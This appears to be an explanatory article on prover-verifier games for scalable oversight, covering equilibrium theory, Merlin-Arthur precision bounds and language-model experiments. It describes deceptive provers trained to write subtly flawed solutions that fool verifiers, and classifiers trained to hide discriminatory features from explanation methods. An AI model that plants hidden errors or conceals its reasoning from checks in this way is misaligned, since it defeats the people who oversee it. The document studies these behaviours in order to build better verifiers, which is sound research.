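Insufficiency is the more serious charge, and the counterexample in Hammond and Adam-Day's appendix doesn't establish it as printed. Every verifier in that example accepts message 1, so the prover never prefers the strategy on which the argument relies. The game's actual equilibrium mixes two of the verifier's rules equally, and it is valid. The problem they are pointing to is real all the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Half of all claims are true, 49% are false in an ordinary way, and 1% are false in a rare way. The verifier can choose between two rules, or mix them:

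| | Error on true claims | Error on ordinary false claims | Error on rare false claims | Average error | Largest error on true claims + largest on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| Rule B | 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.1 |

A verifier that minimises its average error picks the invalid rule A over the valid rule B, even though a prover can then fool it every time on the rare claims.

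Hammond and Adam-Day's repair is to replace the average with the worst case. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and W₀ its highest probability of error on any false one. The losses become:

verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀

prover's loss = W₁ − W₀

Under these losses, the verifier in the example picks rule B. More generally, if the problem has a valid proof system, then a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of the new game (Theorem 8).

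This definition counts a verifier as valid if it accepts every true claim and accepts any false claim at most 90% of the time, so the theorem's "approximate" must be loose enough to include such a verifier. Repeating the check with fresh coin flips would reduce the error, as in the graph example, but it doesn't help with a network that gives the same verdict each time. That network's error on any one claim is either 0 or 1, so a single successful deception raises W₀ to 1.

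Nobody can check every possible claim to find the one on which the verifier does worst, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest two ways round this. One is to add a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim on which the verifier does badly, whereas a deceptive prover looks for misleading arguments. The verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. Proposition 10 shows that this game has the same approximate equilibria as the worst-case game. The adversary must be able to produce any claim and have its correct label, which is difficult in a field where trusted labels are scarce.

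The other way is to minimise the average error over a large sample and hope that this also makes the worst-case error low. Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which it does. The worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error anywhere, and the rule with the lowest average error on the sample must also come close to the lowest possible worst-case error on that sample. Both conditions can fail in the example with the rare claims. A sample of 100 claims has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind. Even if the sample contains some, rule A may have the lower average error.

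A training setup can also require a worst-case guarantee for soundness alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of *Self-Proving Models* (Amit and colleagues, 2025), in which a person specifies the verifier by hand. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the trained model's ability to convince it is measured only on average over inputs. This puts the strict requirement where an error does the most harm, but it works only for tasks where someone can write down the checking procedure.

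### Why training only approximates these equilibria

A leading verifier has to allow for how the prover will react. If θ_v and θ_p are the two networks' weights, and θ_p* is the prover's best response, the slope the verifier should follow has two terms:

dL_v/dθ_v = ∂L_v/∂θ_v + (∂L_v/∂θ_p)(dθ_p*/dθ_v)

Ordinary alternating training uses only the first term. It improves the verifier against the current prover, then the prover against the current verifier. The second term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss, which Hammond and Adam-Day describe as intractable for a large prover. Replacing the inverse with a learning rate gives a known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness), which may fail to converge. Even with the exact term, the convergence result they cite is local, meaning that training reaches the neighbourhood of a strategy that is best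 among similar ones. The result also requires the prover to learn much faster than the verifier, so that the prover stays close to its best response. Their experiments leave out some of these more advanced methods.

On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues instead updated the verifier more often than the prover. They were looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to compute than a verifier-first equilibrium. Every verifier-first equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium, then freeze the verifier and attack it to check whether the equilibrium was also verifier-first.

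Kirchner and colleagues come closer to the verifier-first order, since training the prover against a fixed verifier in each round roughly imitates a follower's best response. They state that there is no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and aim for an approximate local equilibrium. Their rewards also differ from the theorem's. The reward that worked best in practice gives −1 to every solution that scores below average, whether or not it fits the prover's role, so a convincing solution that doesn't fit the role can receive a higher reward than an unconvincing one that does.

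The verifier's half of each round is further from the theory, because the verifier trains on solutions that earlier provers wrote. In the erasure channel, if the prover has so far sent token 0 for every 0 and token 1 for every 1, the verifier has never seen a blank, and its loss is zero whatever the value of q_blank. A leading verifier would set q_blank to 0 in advance, but one trained on past messages leaves it at its initial value until a prover exploits it. With a single blank token, one round of training can correct this, but a word problem has far more possible wrong solutions than any training run has rounds.

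## What can be guaranteed when both provers are imperfect?

Trained networks rarely reach an exact equilibrium. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on how informative the helpful prover's evidence is that doesn't require one. The bound applies to the verifier and both provers at any point in training. It uses two error rates measured on test data, but it also depends on two quantities that usually can't be measured.

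### The Merlin-Arthur classifier

Merlin and Morgana each know an input's true class when they choose which part of it to send. For an image, each selects at most k pixels and can't alter them. Arthur, who doesn't know which of them sent the part, assigns a probability to each class and to "Don't know!".

His loss depends on who sent the part. If c is the true class and A(·) is the probability Arthur gives an answer, then

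L_Merlin = −ln A(c)

L_Morgana = −ln [A(c) + A("Don't know!")]

Arthur's loss = (1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana

Suppose Arthur gives "Don't know!" a probability of 0.8 and each of two classes 0.1. His loss is 2.30 if Merlin sent the part and 0.11 if Morgana did.

The weight γ determines how readily Arthur abstains. If both provers send a part equally often, and it comes equally often from either class, Arthur's loss is lowest when he gives each class a probability of 1 − γ and "Don't know!" the remaining 2γ − 1. When γ is a half or less, he never answers "Don't know!" and guesses instead. "Don't know!" becomes his most likely answer only when γ exceeds two-thirds. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above a half whenever they wanted good soundness, and reported values of 0.67 and 0.75.

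Training runs as follows:

1. Train Arthur on complete inputs.
2. Let Merlin and Morgana select a part of each input in a batch.
3. Update Arthur to lower his weighted loss on those parts.
4. If the provers are neural networks, update Merlin to lower L_Merlin and Morgana to raise L_Morgana.
5. After each pass through the data, train Arthur on complete inputs again, then return to step 2.

A prover can also be an optimiser, an algorithm that searches each input from scratch for the best part. It has no weights to train, so step 4 doesn't apply to it.

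### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's evidence. When Merlin selects part of an input, the precision of that part is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the original. (This differs from the share of accepted claims that are true, which is also called precision.) In the game with boats and islands, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, however well it works as a code.

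For two classes, Theorem 2.11 puts a floor under the average precision of Merlin's selections:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

- ε_c is the completeness error, the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's part. If the share differs between the classes, ε_c is the larger one.
- ε_s is the soundness error, the share of inputs for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, again in the worse class.
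- B is the class imbalance, the frequency of the commoner class divided by that of the rarer one.
- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when parts that are spread over many inputs in one class are crowded into a few inputs in the other.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. It compares how often she finds a convincing part with how often Merlin does, on inputs that contain one of the parts he uses.

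In a simple case, the classes are balanced, κ = 1, ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02. At least 95% of boat pictures then contain a part that Merlin can use to convince Arthur of "boat". Some island pictures may contain such parts too, and Morgana finds them in at most 2% of island pictures. If she searches as well as Merlin (α = 1), she misses few. The odds that a picture with such a part shows an island are then at most 0.02 to 0.95, which is a probability of about 2%. Subtracting this and the 5% of pictures on which Merlin may have failed leaves a guaranteed precision of 0.93.

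But if Morgana finds convincing parts only a tenth as often as Merlin (α = 0.1), up to 20% of island pictures might contain one. The odds become 0.2 to 0.95, a probability of about 17%, and the guarantee falls to 0.78.

Since κ and α enter the formula only as κ/α, one column covers both:

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information about the class (at most 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
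| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

In every row, Morgana fooled the verifier 2% of the time. The guarantee in the last row is worthless, since an empty selection also has a precision of 0.5. A low fooling rate therefore means little unless the deceptive prover was good at finding what would have fooled the verifier.

The guarantee also applies only to average precision, and individual selections can be much less precise. An average of 0.93 ensures that the part Merlin selects has a precision of at least 0.8 for about 65% of inputs, but an average of 0.78 doesn't ensure this for any input.

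### How hard did Morgana search?

Formally, α is the smaller of two ratios, one for each class. A class's ratio is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur on inputs from the other class, divided by Merlin's rate on inputs from the class itself. Both rates count only inputs that contain a part Merlin successfully uses for that class, so Morgana doesn't have to find tricks that Merlin never uses.

If Morgana can try every possible part, α is at least 1. This is practical for small tables of data. For example, a computer can check all 3,432 ways to choose seven entries from a record of 14. This isn't practical for images, so Wäldchen and colleagues argue instead that α should be reasonably large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

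They also construct a case in which that fails. Each image in the first class has only k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same k pixels along with many other non-zero ones. For an image in the first class, Merlin sends all k non-zero pixels. For an image in the second, he sends any k + 1 non-zero pixels. Arthur classifies every image correctly by checking the sum or counting the pixels.

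The k pixels occur in both classes, so they are worthless as evidence. But to exploit this, Morgana has to find k pixels that add up to s in a crowded image. This is the subset-sum problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. So she would almost never fool Arthur, and anyone who assumed α was 1 would wrongly certify a precision of 1. Giving both provers the same algorithm doesn't help, because Morgana's search is much harder than Merlin's.

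Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use their own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier. The same issue arises here, because the result would be reliable only if the auditor's Morgana had as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

### Fish and fruit

κ remains a problem even when Morgana is perfect. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 images in two classes, "one fish or many fruit" and "one fruit or many fish". The first class has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with six different fruits. The second has six images with a different one of those fruits in each, and one image with all six fish.

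Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5. Merlin can still send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 images and fails only on the two crowded ones, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so both error rates are 1/7.

In the first class, each fish appears in one in six of the images that contain any fish. In the second class, the only image with any fish contains them all. The ratio between these shares is 6, which is also the value of κ here. In general, κ is the largest value of this ratio that any set of parts reaches, averaged over the inputs that contain them. With κ = 6, the theorem guarantees a precision of 0.36, which is true but useless. Assuming κ = 1 would give a false guarantee of 0.71. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, both error rates fall to 1% and the false guarantee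 rises to 0.98, while the real precision is still 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of different parts an input contains. For fixed-size rectangles in an image of d pixels, this limit is roughly d. For arbitrary sets of pixels, it is up to 2^d, which is too large to be useful.

They give two reasons to expect less trouble in practice. The first is that Merlin and Arthur would have to learn a fish-and-fruit code from training data that also works on new data, which rules out the most contrived codes. The second is a conjecture that when κ is hard to compute, it is also hard for Merlin to exploit. Neither reason gives a number to put in the formula. Turan and colleagues, who applied the method to larger image collections, state that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They use the theorem to motivate measuring completeness and soundness, and don't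 calculate a guarantee from it.

### The census experiment

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a Merlin who wants to conceal what Arthur relies on has to give something up. Either the real evidence shows, or Morgana can exploit the code, or Arthur's accuracy falls. All three happened in the census experiment, depending on the weight on Morgana and the size of Merlin's penalty:

| Weight on Morgana (γ) | Penalty for sending "sex" | What Merlin sent | Result |
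|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "sex" | Open discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Hidden discrimination, which Morgana can exploit |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "sex" | Open discrimination |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other entries | 45% accuracy |

Methods that explain a network after training offered no such protection. Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task, but also trained each one to hide "sex" from one of six popular explanation methods. Each network was more than 98% accurate, and the method it was trained against no longer gave much weight to "sex".

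The fall to 45% is probably due in part to the limit of one entry per person. An ordinary network that never saw "sex" could still predict it with 75% accuracy from the rest of the record, so Merlin might have done better without the "sex" entry if he could have sent more of the others.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the experiment suggests. From each run with γ = 0.67, the researchers chose the snapshot with the highest completeness among those with at least 90% soundness. With about a dozen entries, κ could be as high as 12. At a soundness error of 0.1, the guaranteed precision would then be below 0.5 even if Merlin never failed. So the guarantee still depends on κ being well below 12, even though Morgana could easily have tried every entry.

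Merlin's success with the "relationship" entry after the researchers restored it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the entry does indicate sex in these records. The guarantee covers only how informative a part is in the data at hand, which may be unrepresentative.

Turan and colleagues tested this limit with computer-generated scenes containing a shortcut, an irrelevant detail such as a grey cube that appeared with one class during training but not in the final test. When every training image had the shortcut, the provers did not consistently help. With three classes, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on images without the shortcut than on images with it, compared with 3.7 points lower for a similar network trained without provers. With seven classes, the drops were 6.2 points with provers and 7.4 without.

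Adding 105 images without the shortcut (1% of the total) made the advantage clear. The drops were then 2.3 points versus 4.3 with three classes, and 3.5 versus 5.5 with seven. Morgana can discredit the grey cube only if an image from another class contains one.

### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because the data is simple enough to measure precision directly. They trained Arthur to tell 2 from 4, or 6 from 9. For each part of an image that Merlin selected, they looked for other images with the same part and checked their class. One part of a 4, for example, occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s.

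They assumed that κ and α were moderate constants and compared the resulting bound with the measured precision. The bound was close to the measurement when Merlin could send many pixels, and far below it when he could send only a few. One reason is that Arthur tends to stop recognizing one of the two digits when Merlin sends very few pixels. The theorem uses the completeness error of the worse class, so the guarantee becomes very weak even if Merlin's evidence for the other digit is excellent.

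The bound was closest to the measured precision when both provers were networks or both were optimisers. It was too pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser, because the network had to apply what it had learned from training images, while the optimiser could search each test image directly.

The bound stayed below the measured precision throughout. Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence for their assumption but call for tests on more datasets. The evidence is fairly weak, because the bound would also hold if κ were very large and Merlin had not found a way to exploit it. The test is also possible only where the guarantee is least needed. In more complex images, a part large enough to indicate the class will seldom occur twice, so the precision can't be measured and compared with the bound.

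### When the deceptive prover stops learning

Training three players against each other is unstable, and some of the instability affects α. When Morgana is a network and Arthur becomes hard to fool, she has little to learn from, and Wäldchen and colleagues found that her network diverges. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable again, she takes a while to recover. Arthur's measured soundness can therefore be highest when Morgana is weakest. Using an optimiser as Morgana avoids this, because it searches each image afresh and can find a new weakness immediately.

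They also tried giving each class its own network. Merlin would use the network for the true class, and Morgana would use whichever network argued best for a wrong class, so that every network would always have something to learn. They expected this to be more stable, but it was much less stable. They suggest that these networks may be more sensitive to Arthur's swings because each has to both help and deceive him.

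No strategy is both perfectly complete and perfectly sound when the parts are small, and the players drifted between completeness and soundness during training. Using larger parts and setting γ above 0.5 made training more stable, but Turan and colleagues still list instability as a limitation of their version.

Because the theorem doesn't require an equilibrium, a developer can stop at any snapshot with good error rates. But the snapshot with the lowest soundness error may just be one where Morgana was failing. It would be safer to freeze Arthur at that snapshot and measure the error again with a fresh search.

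### Extending the game to retrieved documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents that a search system supplies. The language model plays Arthur, who should answer when the document supports an answer and otherwise reply "Reject". Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the document.

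A program, rather than a trained network, chooses what each prover hides. It hides one sentence (or one token) at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin then hides the sentences whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. The program repeats this with the current Arthur throughout training, so Morgana's choices can't become outdated as a trained network's can.

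Arthur's loss weights Merlin's version of the document at 0.5, and Morgana's version and the original document at 0.25 each. On Morgana's version, it averages the loss for giving the correct answer and the loss for rejecting. That average is lowest when Arthur splits his probability evenly between the correct answer and rejection, whereas the original Merlin-Arthur loss doesn't depend on how he splits it.

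Deiseroth and colleagues trained three small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and compared them with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. The ranges below cover the three models and include only questions that a model answered correctly from the full document.

| Question set | Soundness, ordinary | Soundness, with provers | Completeness, ordinary | Completeness, with provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
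| HotpotQA | 24–28% | 90–92% | 98–99% | 90–94% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78–84% | 96–98% | 99% | 95–99% |
| TriviaQA | 91–95% | 85–93% | 98–99% | 99–100% |

The gain is largest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning on it gives a model no examples of when to abstain. On TriviaQA, training with the provers did not improve soundness for one model and lowered it for the other two.

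Deiseroth and colleagues turn such figures into a guarantee by assuming that κ and α are both about 1. They argue that strongly skewed data would be rare in this setting, and that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin. The subset-sum example shows why the second argument isn't sufficient. The assumption also strongly affects the guarantee at these error rates. The 3-billion-parameter model had 94% completeness and 92% soundness on HotpotQA. With balanced classes and κ = 1, this guarantees a precision of 0.86 if α is 1, but the bound drops to an uninformative 0.48 if α is 0.1.

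In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a 2026 article on the website of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu reports that the program's selections agree closely with an exhaustive search. This is the right kind of evidence for a high α, but a document of 40 sentences has more than a trillion possible selections, so an exhaustive check is feasible only for short documents. Hiding one sentence at a time can also miss combinations. If two sentences both state the answer, hiding either alone may change little.

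A weak Morgana lowers the measured soundness error, so the guarantee comes out too high if α stays fixed at 1. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana makes the guarantee too pessimistic, but that is the effect of a weak Merlin, who raises the completeness error.

However strong or weak the guarantee is, training with the provers may teach a model to recognise when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Parcalabescu describes a test with 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the case file didn't settle. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the provers on very different data recognised 20 of the 22. The same model without the provers recognised 11, and Anthropic's much larger Opus 4.8 recognised 16. Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall, but it gave 15 wrong verdicts compared with 5 for the prover-trained model. The sample of 22 is small, and each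 system answered each question only once. The gaps in the file also occurred naturally, so the test provides little evidence about resistance to a deliberate deceiver.

In all these systems, the provers can only choose which parts of the input to show or hide. The theorem needs this restriction because its definition of precision depends on which other inputs contain the same part. An argument that a language model writes in its own words is not part of any input, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

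## What happened when language models were trained this way?

Evidence about arguments that a prover writes in its own words has to come from experiments. The most detailed is still by Kirchner and colleagues, who applied the game to large language models using school arithmetic problems. Their verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds, but it is less clear how much of this came from having both helpful and deceptive roles.

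### Setting up the game

Kirchner and colleagues used problems from GSM, a public collection of school maths problems, and had ChatGPT generate 100,000 more so that a shortage of data wouldn't limit training. They split the problems randomly in half, training the prover on one half and the verifier on the other. This prevented the verifier from scoring the prover's solutions using answers memorised in its own training.

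Both roles used the same basic prompt, which asked for a detailed explanation of every step. For the deceptive role, the prompt also switched on a "dishonest mode". It asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The prompt didn't include the right answer, so the deceptive prover had to avoid it on its own.

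The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong:

loss = −ln σ[V(right) − V(wrong)] + λV²

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Without the last term, the loss is 0.13 when the right solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The last term is a small penalty, averaged over the solutions, that keeps scores centred on zero.

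This loss trains the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem, so a score is not the probability that a solution is right, and equal scores on different problems may not mean equal confidence. Kirchner and colleagues chose the ranking loss for engineering convenience. In early tests, an ordinary loss on single solutions led to much the same overall dynamics.

In round 0, all of the verifier's training solutions came from the prover as it was before the game. In later rounds, solutions from newly trained provers replaced some of these, with an equal share from each earlier round. Each source supplied as many right solutions as wrong ones, so half of the verifier's training solutions were wrong regardless of how often the provers succeeded in their roles.

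Every round began with fresh copies of both models and gave the verifier the same amount of training. Only the pool of solutions changed, so if a verifier from round 4 is harder to fool than one from round 1, the pool must be the reason. The disadvantage is that the deceptive prover never built on what it had learned in earlier rounds. An attacker who kept training the same prover might do better.

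### A reward that puts convincing first

In each role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions to a problem. The training program subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score, then worked out the rewards from what was left. These invented scores show the rule for the helpful role:

| Helpful prover's solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.0 | +2.0 |
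| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | −1.0 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 |

Being right therefore counts only once a solution is more convincing than average.

The deceptive prover's reward swaps the roles of right and wrong solutions. A mildly convincing right solution earns more than an unconvincing wrong one, so training does little to push the prover towards wrong answers until it finds some that convince the verifier. A sharp fall in its accuracy is therefore a sign that it has found a way to fool the verifier.

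### Fooling the verifier takes longer

Both roles' scores rose steadily within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because both roles shared one set of weights, so learning to deceive may have interfered with learning to help.

In the first few rounds, the deceptive prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. But with each round, the deceptive prover needed more training steps before its accuracy fell below 10%. According to OpenAI, training ended once the deceptive prover could no longer find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

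The errors also became subtler. In one wrong solution from round 0, the prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from round 3, there are 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The prover divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake.

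To check whether this was typical, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the deceptive solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. GPT-4 could still find the flaw, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

The rising number of steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kirchner and colleagues partly selected for the trend they report at one verifier size. Using a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, they tuned the share of the pool that came from each earlier round. They chose the share by whether robustness during training increased from round to round.

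### Attacks by separately trained provers

The deceptive prover might also have slowed down because it shared weights with the helpful one. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers from each round with new provers that had no helpful role to learn. They used three rewards:

| Attack | What earns reward | When the attack counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward as in training | Convincing wrong solutions, with convincingness first | 95% of solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones |
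| Wrongness first | The verifier's score if the solution is wrong, and a fixed penalty if it is right | The same |
| Convincing only | The verifier's score, whether the solution is right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of solutions are right |

Over five rounds, the attacks took more and more steps to succeed, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, the attack using the training reward and the convincing-only attack kept working until round 4.

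This is the best evidence in the experiment that the verifiers became more robust, since two of the three rewards were not used in their training. But the attackers were language models trained by reinforcement learning, much like the provers the verifiers had trained against. Kirchner and colleagues describe their set of attacks as far from complete, and suggest adding standard ones, including some in which the attacker can inspect the verifier's internals.

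The definition of success also favours the verifier. An attacker that reliably fooled it on one problem in ten and failed on the rest would probably not raise its average score enough to count as a success. So the results show that a general exploit became harder to find, but not how many wrong solutions the verifier would accept.

In a different test, the verifier picked the best of n solutions to a problem. Half of the solutions were right, so picking at random would succeed half the time. As n grows, the verifier is more likely to see a wrong solution that it badly overrates, and one is enough to make it choose wrongly. To have enough solutions, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 for each test problem.

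Later verifiers picked correct solutions more often. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so the improvement may be partly due to clearer solutions. The wrong solutions also came from the helpful prover, so this test measured how well the verifier handled ordinary errors, not deliberate deception.

### How large should the verifier be?

The training dynamics were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute (10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸). They broke down when the verifier was much smaller than this range or as large as the prover.

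With a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. It began its solution to the problem about Shawna's father by repeatedly offering to define useful concepts and notations. It then turned the ages into dollars, calculated 3 times 5 as 190, and gave the answer as 385 dollars.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. If they are right, a model would make a poor verifier for a copy of itself, even though it would be better at arithmetic than a smaller verifier. They report no results for this game with verifiers between a sixtieth of the prover's size and equal size, so the size at which the benefit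 disappears is unknown.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could also explain the failures at both extremes. They chose the share for each earlier round using a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and reused it for every other size, so the very small and very large verifiers might have done better with their own settings. Tuning can't explain everything, though, because the verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted attacks better than the one they had tuned for.

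### One prover instead of two

To see whether the two roles were necessary, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a single prover with no assigned role. They rewarded it with the verifier's score, regardless of whether its answer was right. They call this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from every stage of its training, added them to the verifier's training pool and started another round. The verifier still trains on wrong solutions that a prover found by trying to convince it, even though this method has no helpful or deceptive prover.

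These verifiers also became more robust. At every verifier size, from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to an equal amount, the prover generally needed more steps in later rounds before its accuracy collapsed, although verifiers with a thousandth of the compute regressed somewhat. Medium-sized verifiers, with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute, gained the most. Kirchner and colleagues report the best-of-n test for only one size, about 1/300, and accuracy on that test also rose.

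When the researchers attacked these verifiers with the two rewards for wrong solutions, robustness increased in some cases but not in others. By contrast, the verifiers trained with two roles became harder to fool under all three rewards, including the convincing-only reward, which was not used in their training. This suggests that the deceptive role made the verifiers robust to a wider range of attacks.

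The size of this advantage is uncertain because the two methods also had different rules for ending a round, and Kirchner and colleagues tuned the pool separately for each. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of solutions and training steps, and change only the reward. Even without separate roles, repeatedly retraining the verifier on wrong solutions that had fooled it clearly achieved a good part of the gain.

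Hammond and Adam-Day used a different task to compare games of this kind with a verifier trained alone. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and the provers were copies of the larger GPT-4o. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. As in the arithmetic experiment, the models were retrained from scratch in each of the eight rounds on all the data collected so far.

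Every game tested, including the Merlin-Arthur game and debate, produced a more accurate verifier than training the verifier alone. The improvements were modest. The largest, about 11%, came from games that let the verifier question the provers over several turns, which the arithmetic verifier couldn't do.

Part of this advantage came from a weakness in how the lone verifier learned. The models trained only on exchanges in which the verifier had judged correctly. The lone verifier rarely accepted programs at first, so this training made it accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label, the lone verifier's accuracy rose sharply, while the games' accuracy changed little, improving in some and falling in others. The measured benefit of provers therefore depends on how well the verifier can learn without them.

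### Can people check the solutions?

A small verifier partly stands in for a person who can't solve the problem without help. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written to convince the verifier were also easier for people to judge.

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, with no verifier. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the prover couldn't solve reliably. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

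Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a milder tension between accuracy and legibility in newer models. They took reasoning from 12 open models, cut it off at various points and had two small models continue from there. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, those from more accurate models tended to be less useful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The pattern is loose, since the most accurate model ranked 11th for usefulness but the third most accurate ranked first. The study also tested whether the small models could continue the reasoning, not whether they could spot errors in it.

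In the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid raters to judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. The raters couldn't use calculators or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. They saw solutions from three sources in random order:

- the helpful prover at the end of each round
- the prover trained only for right answers, at two points in its training
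- the starting model, before any reinforcement learning.

Kirchner and colleagues limited each rater to four hours of work to reduce learning and fatigue. They excluded four raters who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as it went through more rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, so those from early rounds must have been harder. The final prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the prover trained only for right answers.

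Two details of the design limit the result. The test left out problems that a prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the problems in each round, so the set of remaining problems may have changed as the prover improved. Raters were also asked to judge whether the whole solution was valid, whereas the grading program checked only the final answer. A rater could therefore lose credit for noticing faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

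The main test included no deceptive solutions. The evidence on those comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten raters had a minute for each solution. They caught most of the errors, but did worse on solutions from later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

The paper's abstract presents both results as evidence that what is legible to small models is legible to people. The finding for helpful solutions comes from a randomised test with many raters, but the finding that deception became harder for people to detect comes mainly from the pilot, with some indirect support from GPT-4's ratings.

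The pilot also supplied two other human results. Raters' performance on the convincing-only prover's solutions did not improve over three rounds, though fatigue may have hidden an improvement. The other result concerned the helpful prover's solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover, so the conclusion that those solutions were hard to read also depends partly on the pilot.

### A reproduction with open models

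Kim and Lee came closest to repeating the experiment. Their prover was Llama-2-7b and their verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, so the prover had only about five times as many parameters. They used 16,000 school maths problems, split equally between the two models. To speed up training, they told the deceptive prover the right answer, which the original experiment did not do. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and an ordinary loss for the verifier.

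The helpful prover's accuracy again fell later in a round, and the overall loss of accuracy was much greater than in the original. In round 4, the deceptive prover had still not matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee ended the training there.

That failure may be due as much to a weak deceptive prover as to a robust verifier. Llama-2-7b answered only 9.6% of the problems correctly before training, and the method updated only a very small set of added weights. Kim and Lee's run reproduces some of the dynamics, but they did not report attacks by separately trained provers or tests with people, so it can't confirm that the verifier became robust or that people found the solutions easier to check.

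Kim and Lee also ran eight rounds of their own version, in which a "translator" rewrites another model's solution without changing its answer. The deceptive translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, in line with the original experiment. The helpful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, which they take as a sign of better legibility.

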